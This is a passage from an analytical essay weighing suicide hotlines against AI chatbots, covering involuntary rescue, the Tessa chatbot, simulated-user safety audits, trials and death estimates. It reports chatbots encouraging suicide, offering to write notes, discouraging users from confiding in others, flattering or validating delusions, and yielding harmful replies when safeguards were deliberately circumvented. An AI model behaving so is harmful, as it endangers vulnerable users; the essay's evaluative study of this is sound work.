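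A very small effect would be enough to justify 988. If it prevented 1% of American suicides, or about 490 a year, the $534.6 million the government has requested for 2027 would come to about $1.1 million per life saved. That leaves out state spending, but it is similar to the $1.6 million that Levitt and Porter estimated for air bags. State suicide rates vary so much from year to year that researchers could easily miss an effect of this size. Hotlines can therefore be a reasonable bet under a net-benefit standard without proof that they reduce deaths, provided they do little harm.

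### Rescue without consent

The most disputed harm comes from sending police or an ambulance without the caller's consent. Lifeline policy allows this only when a counsellor believes that a caller is about to attempt suicide and nothing less invasive will keep the caller safe. In 2022 the Lifeline's administrator changed its term for the practice from "active rescue" to "involuntary emergency service", which does not assume that the person would otherwise have died.

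*Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) covers reports on 491 calls in which counsellors at eight centres judged the caller to be in immediate danger. On 76% of the calls, the caller agreed to at least one step to stay safe, such as making a safety plan or involving a friend. On 121 calls, or 25%, the counsellor sent emergency services without the caller's consent. Counsellors do this on a much smaller share of all calls, because only a small minority of callers are in immediate danger.

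Supporters of the policy can point to the 19 callers in Mishara's study who had begun a suicide attempt and were not heard to receive effective help. An ambulance might have saved some of them. It is much harder to say how many of the 121 callers would have died, since Gould and colleagues did not follow them up. Gould and colleagues also acknowledge that the warning signs of an imminent attempt lack a firm empirical basis. Counsellors who must decide within minutes will inevitably send police to some people who would have survived anyway.

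Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024), a report by a hotline for transgender people, describes a "pipeline" from hotlines to police involvement and psychiatric hospitalisation that it says is often hidden from the public. The 988 Lifeline's own policy acknowledges that involuntary interventions can be stigmatising and traumatic, and that they may deter people from seeking help again. They may also deter people who have never called. Scientific American reports that many respondents in a recent survey worried about forced hospitalisation, though it also cites a 2024 white paper that found involuntary rescues to be rare.

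Nobody has measured how many people stay away for this reason, or how many of them die. Suppose that 1,000 involuntary interventions prevent 50 deaths, and that an ordinary call lowers a suicidal person's risk of death by 1 in 1,000. The policy would cause more deaths than it prevented only if it deterred more than 50,000 suicidal people from calling. If an ordinary call lowered the risk by 1 in 100, the threshold would be 5,000.

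The argument from deterrence therefore depends on ordinary calls saving lives. If Hansen and colleagues' result means that calls have little effect on deaths, people who avoid the hotline miss out on comfort and support, but few of them die as a result. The objection to police contact does not depend on whether calls save lives, because a frightening visit from the police harms even a person who would have survived without it. That harm also falls more heavily on people who have reason to fear the police.

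A zero-tolerance standard cannot settle the dispute because a hotline that never overrides callers' wishes will eventually let someone die whom an ambulance could have saved, while one that sometimes overrides them will eventually cause serious harm to a person who was in no immediate danger. As a compromise, the Lifeline requires counsellors to try the least invasive option first. This reduces unnecessary interventions but does not rule them out, and callers still cannot know in advance whether a counsellor will send someone to their door.

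### The eating disorders helpline and Tessa

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, closed the helpline its staff and volunteers ran but kept offering Tessa, a chatbot meant to help people at risk of eating disorders. Users then reported that Tessa had repeatedly recommended weight loss, calorie restriction and frequent weighing, and NEDA withdrew it (Salmani and Lewis, 2026, *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*).

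Weight-loss advice might be harmless from a general fitness app, but it could trigger a relapse in someone recovering from an eating disorder. NEDA's users were especially likely to be vulnerable to such advice, so they would have lost almost nothing from a ban on it. Salmani and Lewis describe NEDA's chatbot, Tessa, as rule-based, meaning it followed prepared scripts instead of composing new replies. A charity can check every reply in such a system before release, so a zero-tolerance rule for weight-loss advice was much easier for Tessa to meet than it would be for ChatGPT.

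NEDA was right to take Tessa offline until it was fixed. But the helpline did not come back, so people who wanted to talk to somebody at NEDA now had neither. Tessa was probably a poor substitute for the old helpline even when it worked, but a corrected version might have helped some people compared with having no service at all. The reports of bad advice don't establish how many people Tessa had already helped or harmed.

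Closing the helpline may have been the more consequential decision, but a zero-tolerance standard tends to miss that kind of harm. Users could save Tessa's replies and show them to the public, while someone who became more ill after finding the helpline closed would have left no such record. A regulator who removes a harmful chatbot should therefore ask what support its users will have the next day and whether anyone will pay for it.

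### What hotlines and chatbots each lack

Hotline counsellors are often not clinicians. Of the 132 who reported calls in Gould's 2016 study, 43% were volunteers and 15% were licensed professionals. But all of them had completed Lifeline-approved training, and they had answered crisis calls for an average of four years. The Lifeline's policy is for counsellors to consult a supervisor when they need to. They can also phone the caller again the next day. In an earlier study by Gould's group, 80% of the people interviewed after such follow-up calls said the calls had stopped them from killing themselves, though this figure has the same weaknesses as the 88%.

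Mishara's group found that to reduce suicidal distress, helpers had to guide the conversation and work with the caller on the problem as well as listen sympathetically. A chatbot that mainly reflects a user's feelings back may therefore lack the more useful part of what a good counsellor does.

Hotline counsellors can ask every caller about suicide, as Lifeline standards require, because hotlines have a single purpose and callers expect the question. ChatGPT would annoy most of its users if it asked in every conversation, so it has to work out from what a user says when to ask. A general-purpose chatbot can also spend weeks helping someone with homework before suicide comes up, and by then the user may trust it for reasons unrelated to its ability to handle a crisis.

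Hotlines also have no commercial reason to prolong contact. Other callers are waiting, and a good call prepares the person to manage without the counsellor. In the 2025 interviews, 67% of callers had made a plan for a future crisis. Of these, 73% said that the call had stopped them "a lot", compared with 57% of those without a plan. Better counsellors or more hopeful callers could explain the difference. A company that sells subscriptions or advertising may earn more when a lonely user keeps coming back, so it has less incentive to prevent dependence, though its chatbot will not necessarily encourage it.

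Some of the hotlines' advantages are smaller than they seem. Chatbots often direct suicidal users to a hotline, and hotlines refer many callers to mental health care. Gould, Munfakh and colleagues (2012) found in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* that only about half of the callers who received such a referral used it. In the 2025 interviews, callers who received a referral were no less likely to have suicidal thoughts afterwards.

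Chatbots have some advantages over hotlines. They answer at once and don't tire, and a user can return every day, as Stephen does. Someone who fears the police may tell a chatbot what they would hide from a counsellor. A company can also correct a fault for all its users in a single update, whereas the Lifeline had to retrain counsellors at more than a hundred independent centres, though an update can introduce a new fault just as quickly. If companies shared transcripts with suitable privacy protections, outside researchers could repeat Mishara's study on a far larger scale.

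Chatbots may also reach people whom hotlines do not. Scientific American reports that in Ueda-Ballmer's survey of adults under 50, far more people named generative AI than 988 as a possible source of support. *AI or Human Support for Suicide Prevention?* surveyed 1,024 severely distressed adults in Japan about whether they would use a crisis chat service if they felt suicidal. About 21% would use one staffed by people and 20% would use one run by AI, but these were mostly the same people. Only 3.9% would use the AI service but not the human one, and 75% would use neither.

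## What is known about chatbots and suicidal users

Researchers have listened to hotline calls and interviewed callers afterwards. Chatbot researchers have far more text to read, but much of it comes from simulated users, and they have rarely tracked what happened to real suicidal users. In *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm*, Kelly, Franz and colleagues (2026) searched for research up to December 2025 and found 29 papers, 20 of which only audited chatbots' replies. They call for studies that follow users over time and measure clinical outcomes.

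To measure a chatbot's effect on suicidal behaviour, a study needs real users, a comparison group and a record of what those users did. Each of the main kinds of evidence lacks at least one of these.

| Kind of evidence | Real users | Comparison group | Suicidal behaviour recorded | How close to an effect on suicidal behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial of a therapy chatbot | Yes | Yes | No, symptoms only | Closest, but with the wrong outcome |
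| Users who say a chatbot saved them | Yes | No | Yes, by their own account | Weak |
| Transcripts from reported deaths | Yes | No | Yes | Weak in general, sometimes strong for one case |
| Human escalation in a mental health chatbot | Yes | No | Mostly thoughts, not behaviour | Weak |
| Surveys about use of professional care | Yes | No | No | Remote |
| Tests with simulated users | No | Other chatbots | No | Remote |
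| Estimates of how many users are suicidal | Yes | No | No | Not a measure of effect |

### How many users talk about suicide

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people in the first group and 560,000 in the second, with some people in both.

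OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of such conversations, asked outside mental health experts to review them, and used software to look for matches in real traffic. To catch more people at risk, the software must also flag more people who are not, and OpenAI accepted some false alarms. Because these conversations are so rare, even a few false alarms have a large effect on the estimate. Suppose 0.11% of users really show signs of planning, and the software finds 90% of them but also flags 0.05% of everyone else. It would flag 0.15% of users, a third of them wrongly.

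The estimate also leaves out suicidal users who never say anything explicit. OpenAI warned that its figures could change materially as its methods improved, and that later figures might not be comparable. The October 2025 figures describe a typical week, so they do not show whether the same people are counted every week or new ones.

For *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. They found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% in the group's 2024 survey, which used slightly different wording. Of these users in the 2025 survey, about 43% asked at least once a month and 6% asked daily or almost daily. About 92% found the advice at least somewhat helpful, but only 25% found it very helpful. The researchers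 caution that users may be responding to flattery instead of good advice.

Of those who had asked a chatbot, 63.3% had told nobody about it, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. This resembles Reiley's account of her daughter, but the survey asked whether they had told anyone about using the chatbot, not about their distress. A teenager might tell a friend that she feels hopeless without mentioning that she has also told ChatGPT. The survey also did not ask about suicide, so it cannot show how many of these young people were at risk.

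In October 2025, Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues surveyed 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 from a commercial panel for *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, and 35% used AI for mental health support at least once a week. People who had thought about suicide in the past year were no more likely than others to use it, after the researchers adjusted for depression, anxiety and other differences. But their odds of being heavy users, such as people who spent at least half an hour on it five or six days a week, were 2.4 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.9). Suicidal people may therefore account for a larger share of these conversations than of the users. However, only 99 people in the sample were heavy users, and the survey cannot show whether heavy use made anyone more suicidal or whether the most distressed people had more to talk about.

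### What a transcript can establish

A transcript from a reported death shows what the user disclosed, what the chatbot replied, and whether and when it offered a crisis referral. That is enough to apply a zero-tolerance rule for outputs. Some chats that families have disclosed in lawsuits appear to break any such rule. According to Speaking of Suicide, in the most dangerous cases chatbots have encouraged people to act on suicidal thoughts, offered to write suicide notes and discouraged them from confiding in anyone else.

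Causation is harder to establish, but some transcripts are better evidence of it than others. Suppose a user writes that he will put off suicide until he has spoken to his brother, the chatbot argues against telling the brother, and the user decides not to tell him and dies by suicide that night. The chatbot very probably removed one chance of rescue. If he had instead arrived with a settled plan and ignored everything the chatbot wrote, his death would be little evidence that the chatbot contributed. In both cases, the transcript leaves out most of what was happening in his life.

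The chat record may also make the chatbot look more important than it was. Freedenthal cites one study in which half of the people who died by suicide had denied having suicidal thoughts within the previous week, and another in which only 45% had let anyone know, directly or indirectly. If someone tells a chatbot what they hide from everyone else, the chat will be the fullest record of their last weeks whether or not the chatbot influenced them.

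Reported deaths are also an unrepresentative sample. The 11 that Freedenthal counted became known through news reports, usually because a relative found the conversations and spoke about them. A death is much less likely to be counted if the person deleted the chats or the family kept them private. Cases in which the chatbot responded well but the person still died are also less likely to make the news. Researchers cannot search for missed cases the way NHTSA did with air bags, because death certificates do not record chatbot use.

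### Tests with simulated users

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by having one AI model play a suicidal person and talk to many chatbots under the same conditions. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government regulator, ran such a test, called MIRROR-Eval, with the research organisation FAR.AI (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*). Between May and July 2026, the researchers collected 960 conversations of 20 exchanges each from six products. The six simulated users, including teenagers and an elderly widow, were either thinking about suicide or planning it.

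Another model, GPT-5.4, then read the chatbots' replies and gave them a "red flag" for each harmful behaviour it found. The nine kinds of harmful behaviour included shaming the user, agreeing with hopeless beliefs, and encouraging the user to act. Companion apps averaged 15.1 red flags per conversation, compared with 5.0 for general-purpose chatbots.

| Product | Red flags per conversation | Conversations with five or more |
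|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 17.4 | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | about 16 | 85.0% |
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | about 15 | 92.5% |
| Replika | 12.0 | 76.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0 | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 4.5 | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.4 | 10.0% |

The approximate figures are calculated from other averages in the study. Grok is a general-purpose chatbot but did as badly as the companion app Replika, so a rule that applied only to companion apps would miss one of the worst performers. Without Grok, the general-purpose average would fall from 5.0 to about 2.7.

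The products differed most when the simulated user had a plan. Replika's average rose from 6.0 red flags when the user was thinking about suicide to 18.0 when the user was planning it, while GPT-5.5's fell from 3.0 to 1.3. Grok recognised the crisis in 85% of conversations but still gave many harmful replies. The companion apps often listened without judgment but rarely referred the user to human help.

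MIRROR-Eval applies something close to a zero-tolerance standard, because one red flag makes the whole conversation "red" however good the other replies are. Every product fails by this standard, with at least one red flag in 46.7% of Claude Sonnet 5's conversations and 48.3% of GPT-5.5's. A reply that takes the place of professional care counts as much as one that urges the user to act, so two "red" conversations could carry very different risks.

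The scoring also needs more checking. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours, and two disagreed with the definition of "substituting professional care", but none of the six checked how GPT-5.4 had applied the definitions to the conversations. GPT-5.4 also comes from the same company as one of the chatbots it judged. These problems make small differences between products unreliable, though they are unlikely to explain the wide gap between Character.AI and Claude.

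Kelly and colleagues reviewed earlier audits with milder results. Chatbots gave few overtly harmful replies under ordinary conditions, although deliberate attempts to get around the safeguards easily produced them. Chatbots did worst when the user's risk was moderate or the disclosure ambiguous. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study with a similar result, in which researchers put 30 questions to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 100 times each. All three declined to answer the most dangerous questions, but none reliably distinguished between intermediate levels of risk.

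### Risk that builds over many turns

Most of the harm in a conversation may come from replies that would look acceptable on their own. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied this using SIM-VAIL, a test that simulates users with depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment who seek something from the chatbot, such as reassurance or agreement. The researchers ran 810 conversations of up to 10 exchanges with nine models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, and used another model to score each reply from 1 to 10 for how concerning it was.

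Scores rose as the conversations went on, fastest for users with mania or psychosis. The researchers think ordinary support can worsen particular illnesses. Telling someone that their fears make sense comforts most people, but it can reinforce a delusion in someone with psychosis, who then returns with a stronger version of it. A list of forbidden outputs would not prevent this, because the harm can build up without any single reply breaking a rule.

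The test's design explains part of the rise, because the simulated user was instructed to provoke a failure and could end the conversation as soon as it got one. The results therefore do not show how often ordinary conversations deteriorate. In a more informative follow-up experiment, the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's subsequent replies were less concerning, and the difference lasted at least five exchanges. This suggests that a company that detected trouble early could improve the rest of the conversation by changing one message.

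This experiment shows a counterfactual directly by restarting the software from the same point with a different reply, which is impossible to do with a human user.

SIM-VAIL and MIRROR-Eval used different scoring and different versions of the models, but in both, Claude scored lowest and Grok highest among the general-purpose chatbots. In SIM-VAIL, newer models were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. The agreement between the two tests suggests that companies' choices strongly affect what their chatbots say to vulnerable people.

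### What a simulated user cannot show

Tests with simulated users cannot show whether a real person would die, recover or call a friend after the conversation. They score the chatbot's replies instead, on the assumption that clinicians know which ones are dangerous. That assumption is reasonable for replies that encourage suicide, but less certain for subtler faults. Someone might take a correct hotline referral as a rejection, and a clumsy, over-agreeable reply might keep someone talking until the urge passes.

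It is also unclear how closely the simulated users resemble suicidal people. Clinicians rated samples from SIM-VAIL 4.15 out of 5 for realism on average. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians gave mixed ratings for realism to 90 conversations between simulated users and GPT-4o, GPT-5 or a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. The clinicians largely agreed with each other, and with an automated judge, about which replies were unsafe. So these tests can grade a reply consistently, even if a real user might never have prompted it.

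A test of 20 exchanges also can't reproduce the habit, trust or dependence that may form in a longer relationship with a chatbot. Stephen has talked to ChatGPT almost every day since her crisis, and it may affect her in these ways.

Researchers deliberately test chatbots on difficult cases, so test results do not show how often chatbots fail in ordinary use. OpenAI makes this point about its own tests. In October 2025 it reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. It also estimated that undesired replies on this subject had fallen by 65% in real traffic, but it did not give the rate before or after the fall. A 65% fall could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%, which would leave very different numbers of suicidal users with a bad reply.

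### Replika users who said it saved them

The most cited evidence of benefit comes from *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024), a late 2021 survey of 1,006 adult students who had used Replika, a companion chatbot, for more than a month. Thirty of them (3%) wrote, unprompted, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One called it "solely responsible for me not taking my own life" on at least one occasion.

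These users brought it up themselves, which strengthens the evidence. Hotline callers credited the call with stopping them far more often when interviewers asked directly than when interviewers asked an open question. The 3% cannot be compared with the hotline figures, because most of the Replika users may never have been suicidal. Some users who felt that Replika had saved them may not have thought to mention it.

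The sample excludes the people most likely to have been harmed. Anyone who had given up on Replika within a month was ineligible, and anyone who had died could not answer. The researchers emailed people from a list of the app's users and offered a $20 gift card for a survey that took up to an hour. People who liked the product would be more likely to accept. Elbarbary and colleagues rate the survey as a high concern for bias, and Maples and colleagues themselves say the positive findings need further study.

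The paper is also inconsistent about what the 30 people reported. Its summary says Replika "halted their suicidal ideation", whereas the results section says it stopped them from attempting suicide. These are different outcomes, since someone can decide not to attempt suicide and still have suicidal thoughts. As with the hotline callers, the 30 answers are not a count of deaths prevented.

Replika has changed since then. In 2021 it combined a language model with scripts written by clinical psychologists, and it immediately referred users to crisis services if they used certain suicide-related words. Five years later, it averaged 12 red flags per conversation in MIRROR-Eval. Both results could be correct, since the survey recorded what grateful users remembered and the test recorded what a later version wrote to simulated users. Regulators can't tell from either one how today's Replika affects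 its users.

### The Therabot trial

Only a comparison group can show whether people would have improved without a chatbot. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reported the first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI. The researchers' team at Dartmouth College had developed the chatbot, Therabot, using dialogues that experts wrote in the style of cognitive behavioural therapy. The researchers used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned them to Therabot or a waiting list.

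Therabot prompted its users every day for four weeks and remained available for another four. At four and eight weeks, symptoms of all three conditions had fallen significantly more in the Therabot group than in the waiting-list group. Participants who used it sent an average of 260 messages and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a therapist.

A treatment can easily outperform a waiting list, because people on the list receive no attention and know that they are missing the treatment. But the comparison is realistic for many patients. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) quotes Nicholas Jacobson, one of the researchers, as saying that the United States has an average of 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. The trial is good evidence that Therabot is better than nothing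 for such patients. Researchers do not know whether it is better than a therapist or an hour a week with a friendly person.

Staff watched the conversations. They intervened 15 times because of safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected Therabot 13 times after inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. The trial's good safety record is therefore partly due to the staff, and a company that released Therabot without such supervision could not rely on these results.

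The results are even less informative about ChatGPT or Character.AI. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) quotes the researchers' warning that companion chatbots may be engaging but "are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms".

A fall in depression does not prove a fall in suicidal behaviour, as the antidepressant trials in young adults showed. The Therabot researchers recruited people for their depression, anxiety or eating problems, not because they were suicidal, and many trials of digital treatments exclude people with recent suicidal thoughts. The sample was also far too small to detect any plausible effect of Therabot on suicide attempts. If 1% of the people on the waiting list had attempted suicide during the study, that would have been about one person.

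### When a clinician follows up

If human supervision made Therabot safer, developers might add it to other chatbots. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) tried this with Sona, a mental health chatbot whose alerts go to a team of clinicians. In July 2026, 650 adults with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety joined the main phase of the study. The clinicians received an alert if a participant's questionnaire answers included thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead, or if a language model found signs of suicidal thinking in a finished conversation.

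Over 30 days, 172 of the 650 users triggered 284 alerts. Clinicians first tried to contact them after an average of 11.5 minutes, but reached only 73 people, or 42.4%. In an earlier phase, when clinicians called and emailed but did not text, they reached 31%. More than half of the people they never reached kept chatting with Sona.

Of 71 completed risk assessments, 30 found no recent suicidal thoughts and no past attempt, 40 found some risk but no current suicidal thoughts, and one found an acute crisis. The person in crisis had triggered an alert at the start of the study, but clinicians could not reach them. A month later the person replied to a text message and described a concrete plan. The clinician asked the county crisis service for a welfare check, and police visited. The person denied any intent to die and did not go to hospital. As with involuntary rescues by hotlines, it is unclear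 whether the visit saved a life.

The study did not test whether any of this reduced suicidal behaviour. Of the 83 people who reported suicidal thoughts at the start and completed the follow-up, 45 no longer reported them a month later. But the study had no comparison group, and many might have improved without a call. The seven users interviewed after triggering alerts generally welcomed the contact, but several were surprised by it even though the app had told them it might happen.

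Sona's alerts also suggest how much OpenAI's estimate may miss. At the start, 133 users reported thoughts of death or self-harm on the questionnaire, but conversations produced only 50 alerts in the following month. The software was not obviously at fault, since it flagged all 58 conversations with active suicidal thoughts in a separate set labelled by experts, and clinicians who reviewed the relevant Sona chats found no active cases it had missed. Many people report such thoughts when asked on a questionnaire but don't mention them in conversation, and ChatGPT does not routinely ask.

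Freedenthal wants AI companies to employ permanent teams of mental health professionals who can take over when a user intends to act soon. Sona, a small service, comes close to this. If each of the 1.2 million ChatGPT users with explicit signs took 15 minutes of a clinician's time, OpenAI would need 7,500 clinicians working 40 hours a week, although limiting the service to people in immediate danger would greatly reduce that number. Having clinicians take over might also drive some users away. One reader told Freedenthal that being able to say she was suicidal without anyone calling the police had helped keep her alive.

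### Whether chatbots replace other help

A chatbot that never gave a harmful reply could still do harm by drawing people away from someone who would have helped them more. Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, asked 58 people with significant depression or anxiety whom they would turn to if they had suicidal thoughts. Participants were less likely to turn to a chatbot than to friends and family or professionals. Those more willing to use a chatbot were no more or less willing to seek those other kinds of help overall. But when the researchers controlled for general willingness to seek help, people more willing to use a chatbot were less willing to turn to friends.

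That last result is consistent with chatbots replacing friends, but also with lonely people having fewer friends to turn to. The sample is tiny, and the answers describe what people expect to do in a crisis, which may be quite different from what they actually do.

Ueda and colleagues found that, among 511 AI users who had ever seen a mental health professional, 28.4% said they had seen one less often since they began using AI for support. The figure varied greatly between groups.

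| AI users who had ever seen a professional | Number | Less often | About the same | More often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 511 | 28.4% | 57.3% | 14.3% |
| Now in treatment | 172 | 15.7% | 58.7% | 25.6% |
| Treated only in the past | 339 | 34.8% | 56.6% | 8.6% |
| Heavy AI users | 83 | 50.6% | 37.3% | 12.0% |
| Suicidal thoughts in the past year | 120 | 30.0% | 54.2% | 15.8% |
| No suicidal thoughts in the past year | 391 | 27.9% | 58.3% | 13.8% |

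Of the 145 people who reported fewer visits, 118 were no longer in treatment. Some may have stopped because AI seemed good enough, but others will have recovered, lost their insurance or finished a planned course of therapy. People who do not use AI also leave treatment for these reasons, and the survey has no equivalent figure for them. Among people still in treatment, more reported an increase in visits than a decrease, but this comparison is no more conclusive because it excludes anyone who had given up professional care entirely.

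The figures for heavy users are more worrying, because half of them reported fewer visits and suicidal people were more likely to be heavy users. Suicidal thoughts alone made almost no difference to the answers. McBain and colleagues found that young people who had recently discussed their mental health with a doctor were more likely to ask chatbots for advice, which suggests many use both. In the Replika survey, 23% of the users outside the group of 30 said it had encouraged their relationships with other people and 8% said it had displaced them, but most mentioned neither.

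Fewer visits would matter more to someone whose therapist was keeping them safe than to someone who had gained nothing from treatment. None of these surveys distinguishes between these patients. A trial could do so by randomly offering some patients a chatbot alongside their usual care, then counting appointments, suicide attempts and contacts with friends and family in both groups.

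## Estimating deaths caused and deaths prevented

Because suicide is rare, even a large trial of a chatbot might record too few deaths to compare. For now, researchers can only estimate whether chatbots cause more deaths than they prevent, and the best-known estimates start from the number of users who die. Inferring a chatbot's effect from that number also requires a good estimate of how many users would have died without the chatbot.

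### The deaths to expect anyway

More than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, according to the World Health Organization's page *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*. That is about 13,800 a week. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, about 11% of the world's population. If these users die by suicide at the average rate, about 1,500 of them die each week, or about 79,000 a year, even if ChatGPT has no effect on anyone.

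This base rate grows as ChatGPT gains users. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, according to a Chinese news report, DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. That raises the expected number of suicides among users to about 2,000 a week. A newspaper could report that suicides among ChatGPT users had risen by a third in ten months, although the chatbot had become no more dangerous.

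ChatGPT users' suicide rate probably differs from the average. Young children rarely use ChatGPT and rarely die by suicide, which alone puts the average user at higher risk than the average person. But 73% of suicides happen in low- and middle-income countries, where fewer people may use ChatGPT. The true base rate could easily be half or twice the average.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did a similar calculation in a September 2025 interview with the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson. He took 15,000 suicides a week, assumed that 10% of the world talks to ChatGPT, and estimated that 1,500 of the people who die each week had talked to it. "They probably talked about it. We probably didn't save their lives," he said, according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2025). His result matches the one above because he used the same method, so neither figure confirms the other.

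Altman's calculation doesn't show that these people probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide, as he said, and OpenAI's own figures give some reason to doubt it. If 0.15% of 900 million weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, that is 1.35 million people. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, quotes Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre. He said that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four die by suicide over the next couple of years. At that rate, about 450 of the 1.35 million would die in an average week. If we instead assume a risk of 200 per 100,000 a year, about 14 times the American average, about 50 would die. Many of the 1,500 may therefore have told ChatGPT nothing explicit that week, although some could have done so earlier or hinted at it.

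Press reports strayed further from Altman's calculation. Fortune (2025) described 1,500 people with suicidal thoughts who may have spoken to the system and then killed themselves. ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned* gave the figure as 1,500 people a week who "may be at risk". That confuses expected deaths with people in danger. OpenAI's estimate of users with explicit signs of risk is about 900 times larger.

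The 1,500 is not a measure of harm either, because Altman calculated it from population statistics, not from a count of users who died. If ChatGPT prevented 300 deaths a week and caused 100, about 1,300 users would die each week. If it caused 300 and prevented 100, about 1,700 would die. His calculation gives 1,500 in both cases.

### Lawsuits and grateful users

A count of lawsuits at least refers to real people, but it depends on whether a family finds the conversations, wants to sue and can get a lawyer. In February 2026 OpenAI said a California court had combined several mental health cases into one proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. When lawyers file cases in a batch, the total jumps without any change in the number of deaths.

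Databases of AI incidents have a similar gap. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that a harmful chatbot reply is unlikely to be recorded unless physical harm follows, and that most of the high-profile suicide cases involve teenagers. Teenagers account for a small share of all suicides, so either chatbots are especially dangerous to them or cases with young victims get more attention from the press and the courts. The cases alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

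The same paper tries to avoid the problem by using OpenAI's figures on replies. It concludes that the total number of harmful replies rose because use grew faster than the failure rate fell. For that to be true after a 65% fall in the failure rate, the number of relevant conversations must have nearly tripled. This is plausible over two years of rapid growth, but even with a correct count of harmful replies, we would not know how many of them changed what a user did.

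Deaths are also better documented than rescues. Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, parents or best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Because she died, her family and the public learned what she had written. Someone who confides in ChatGPT, feels calmer and goes to sleep also leaves a transcript, but nobody has a reason to read it or contact a reporter. Even that person may not know whether they would otherwise have attempted suicide.

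Companies, by contrast, hear from people who credit chatbots with saving their lives. Altman told Carlson that he hears "all day" about lives ChatGPT has saved. But counting grateful users can greatly overstate the number of lives saved, as it does with hotline callers. By Litman's figures, if 100 people at high risk all survived for two years and all thanked a chatbot, it could have saved at most three or four of them, because the rest would have lived anyway. Some of the deaths in lawsuits would likewise have happened without a chatbot, so counting them all overstates the deaths caused. There is no reason to expect the two overestimates to cancel out.

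Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* argues that we understand suicide too poorly to blame chatbots for it. It describes a psychiatrist who lost three patients, none of whom had told him they intended to harm themselves, and a woman who suddenly became suicidal during an evening at the cinema. She would truthfully have denied any plan if her psychiatrist had asked at her last appointment. The article is right that using a chatbot before dying does not show that the chatbot caused the death. But researchers can measure an average effect without explaining each death. Nobody could predict which children would become suicidal on an antidepressant, yet the pooled trials showed that the risk had doubled.

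### A ledger with invented rates

Nobody can count the deaths caused and prevented, but we can state assumptions and calculate what follows. Let *N* be the number of at-risk users in a week, *s* the share whose deaths the chatbot prevents and *k* the share whose deaths it causes. The chatbot then prevents *N*(*s* − *k*) more deaths than it causes that week. With 1.35 million at-risk users, changing either share by one per 100,000 changes this result by 13.5 deaths a week, or about 700 a year. The rates in this table are invented.

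| Deaths caused per 100,000 at-risk users a week | Deaths prevented per 100,000 at-risk users a week | Caused in a year | Prevented in a year | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 700 | 1,400 | 700 fewer deaths |
| 2 | 2 | 1,400 | 1,400 | No change |
| 3 | 2 | 2,100 | 1,400 | 700 more deaths |
| 2 | 1 | 1,400 | 700 | 700 more deaths |

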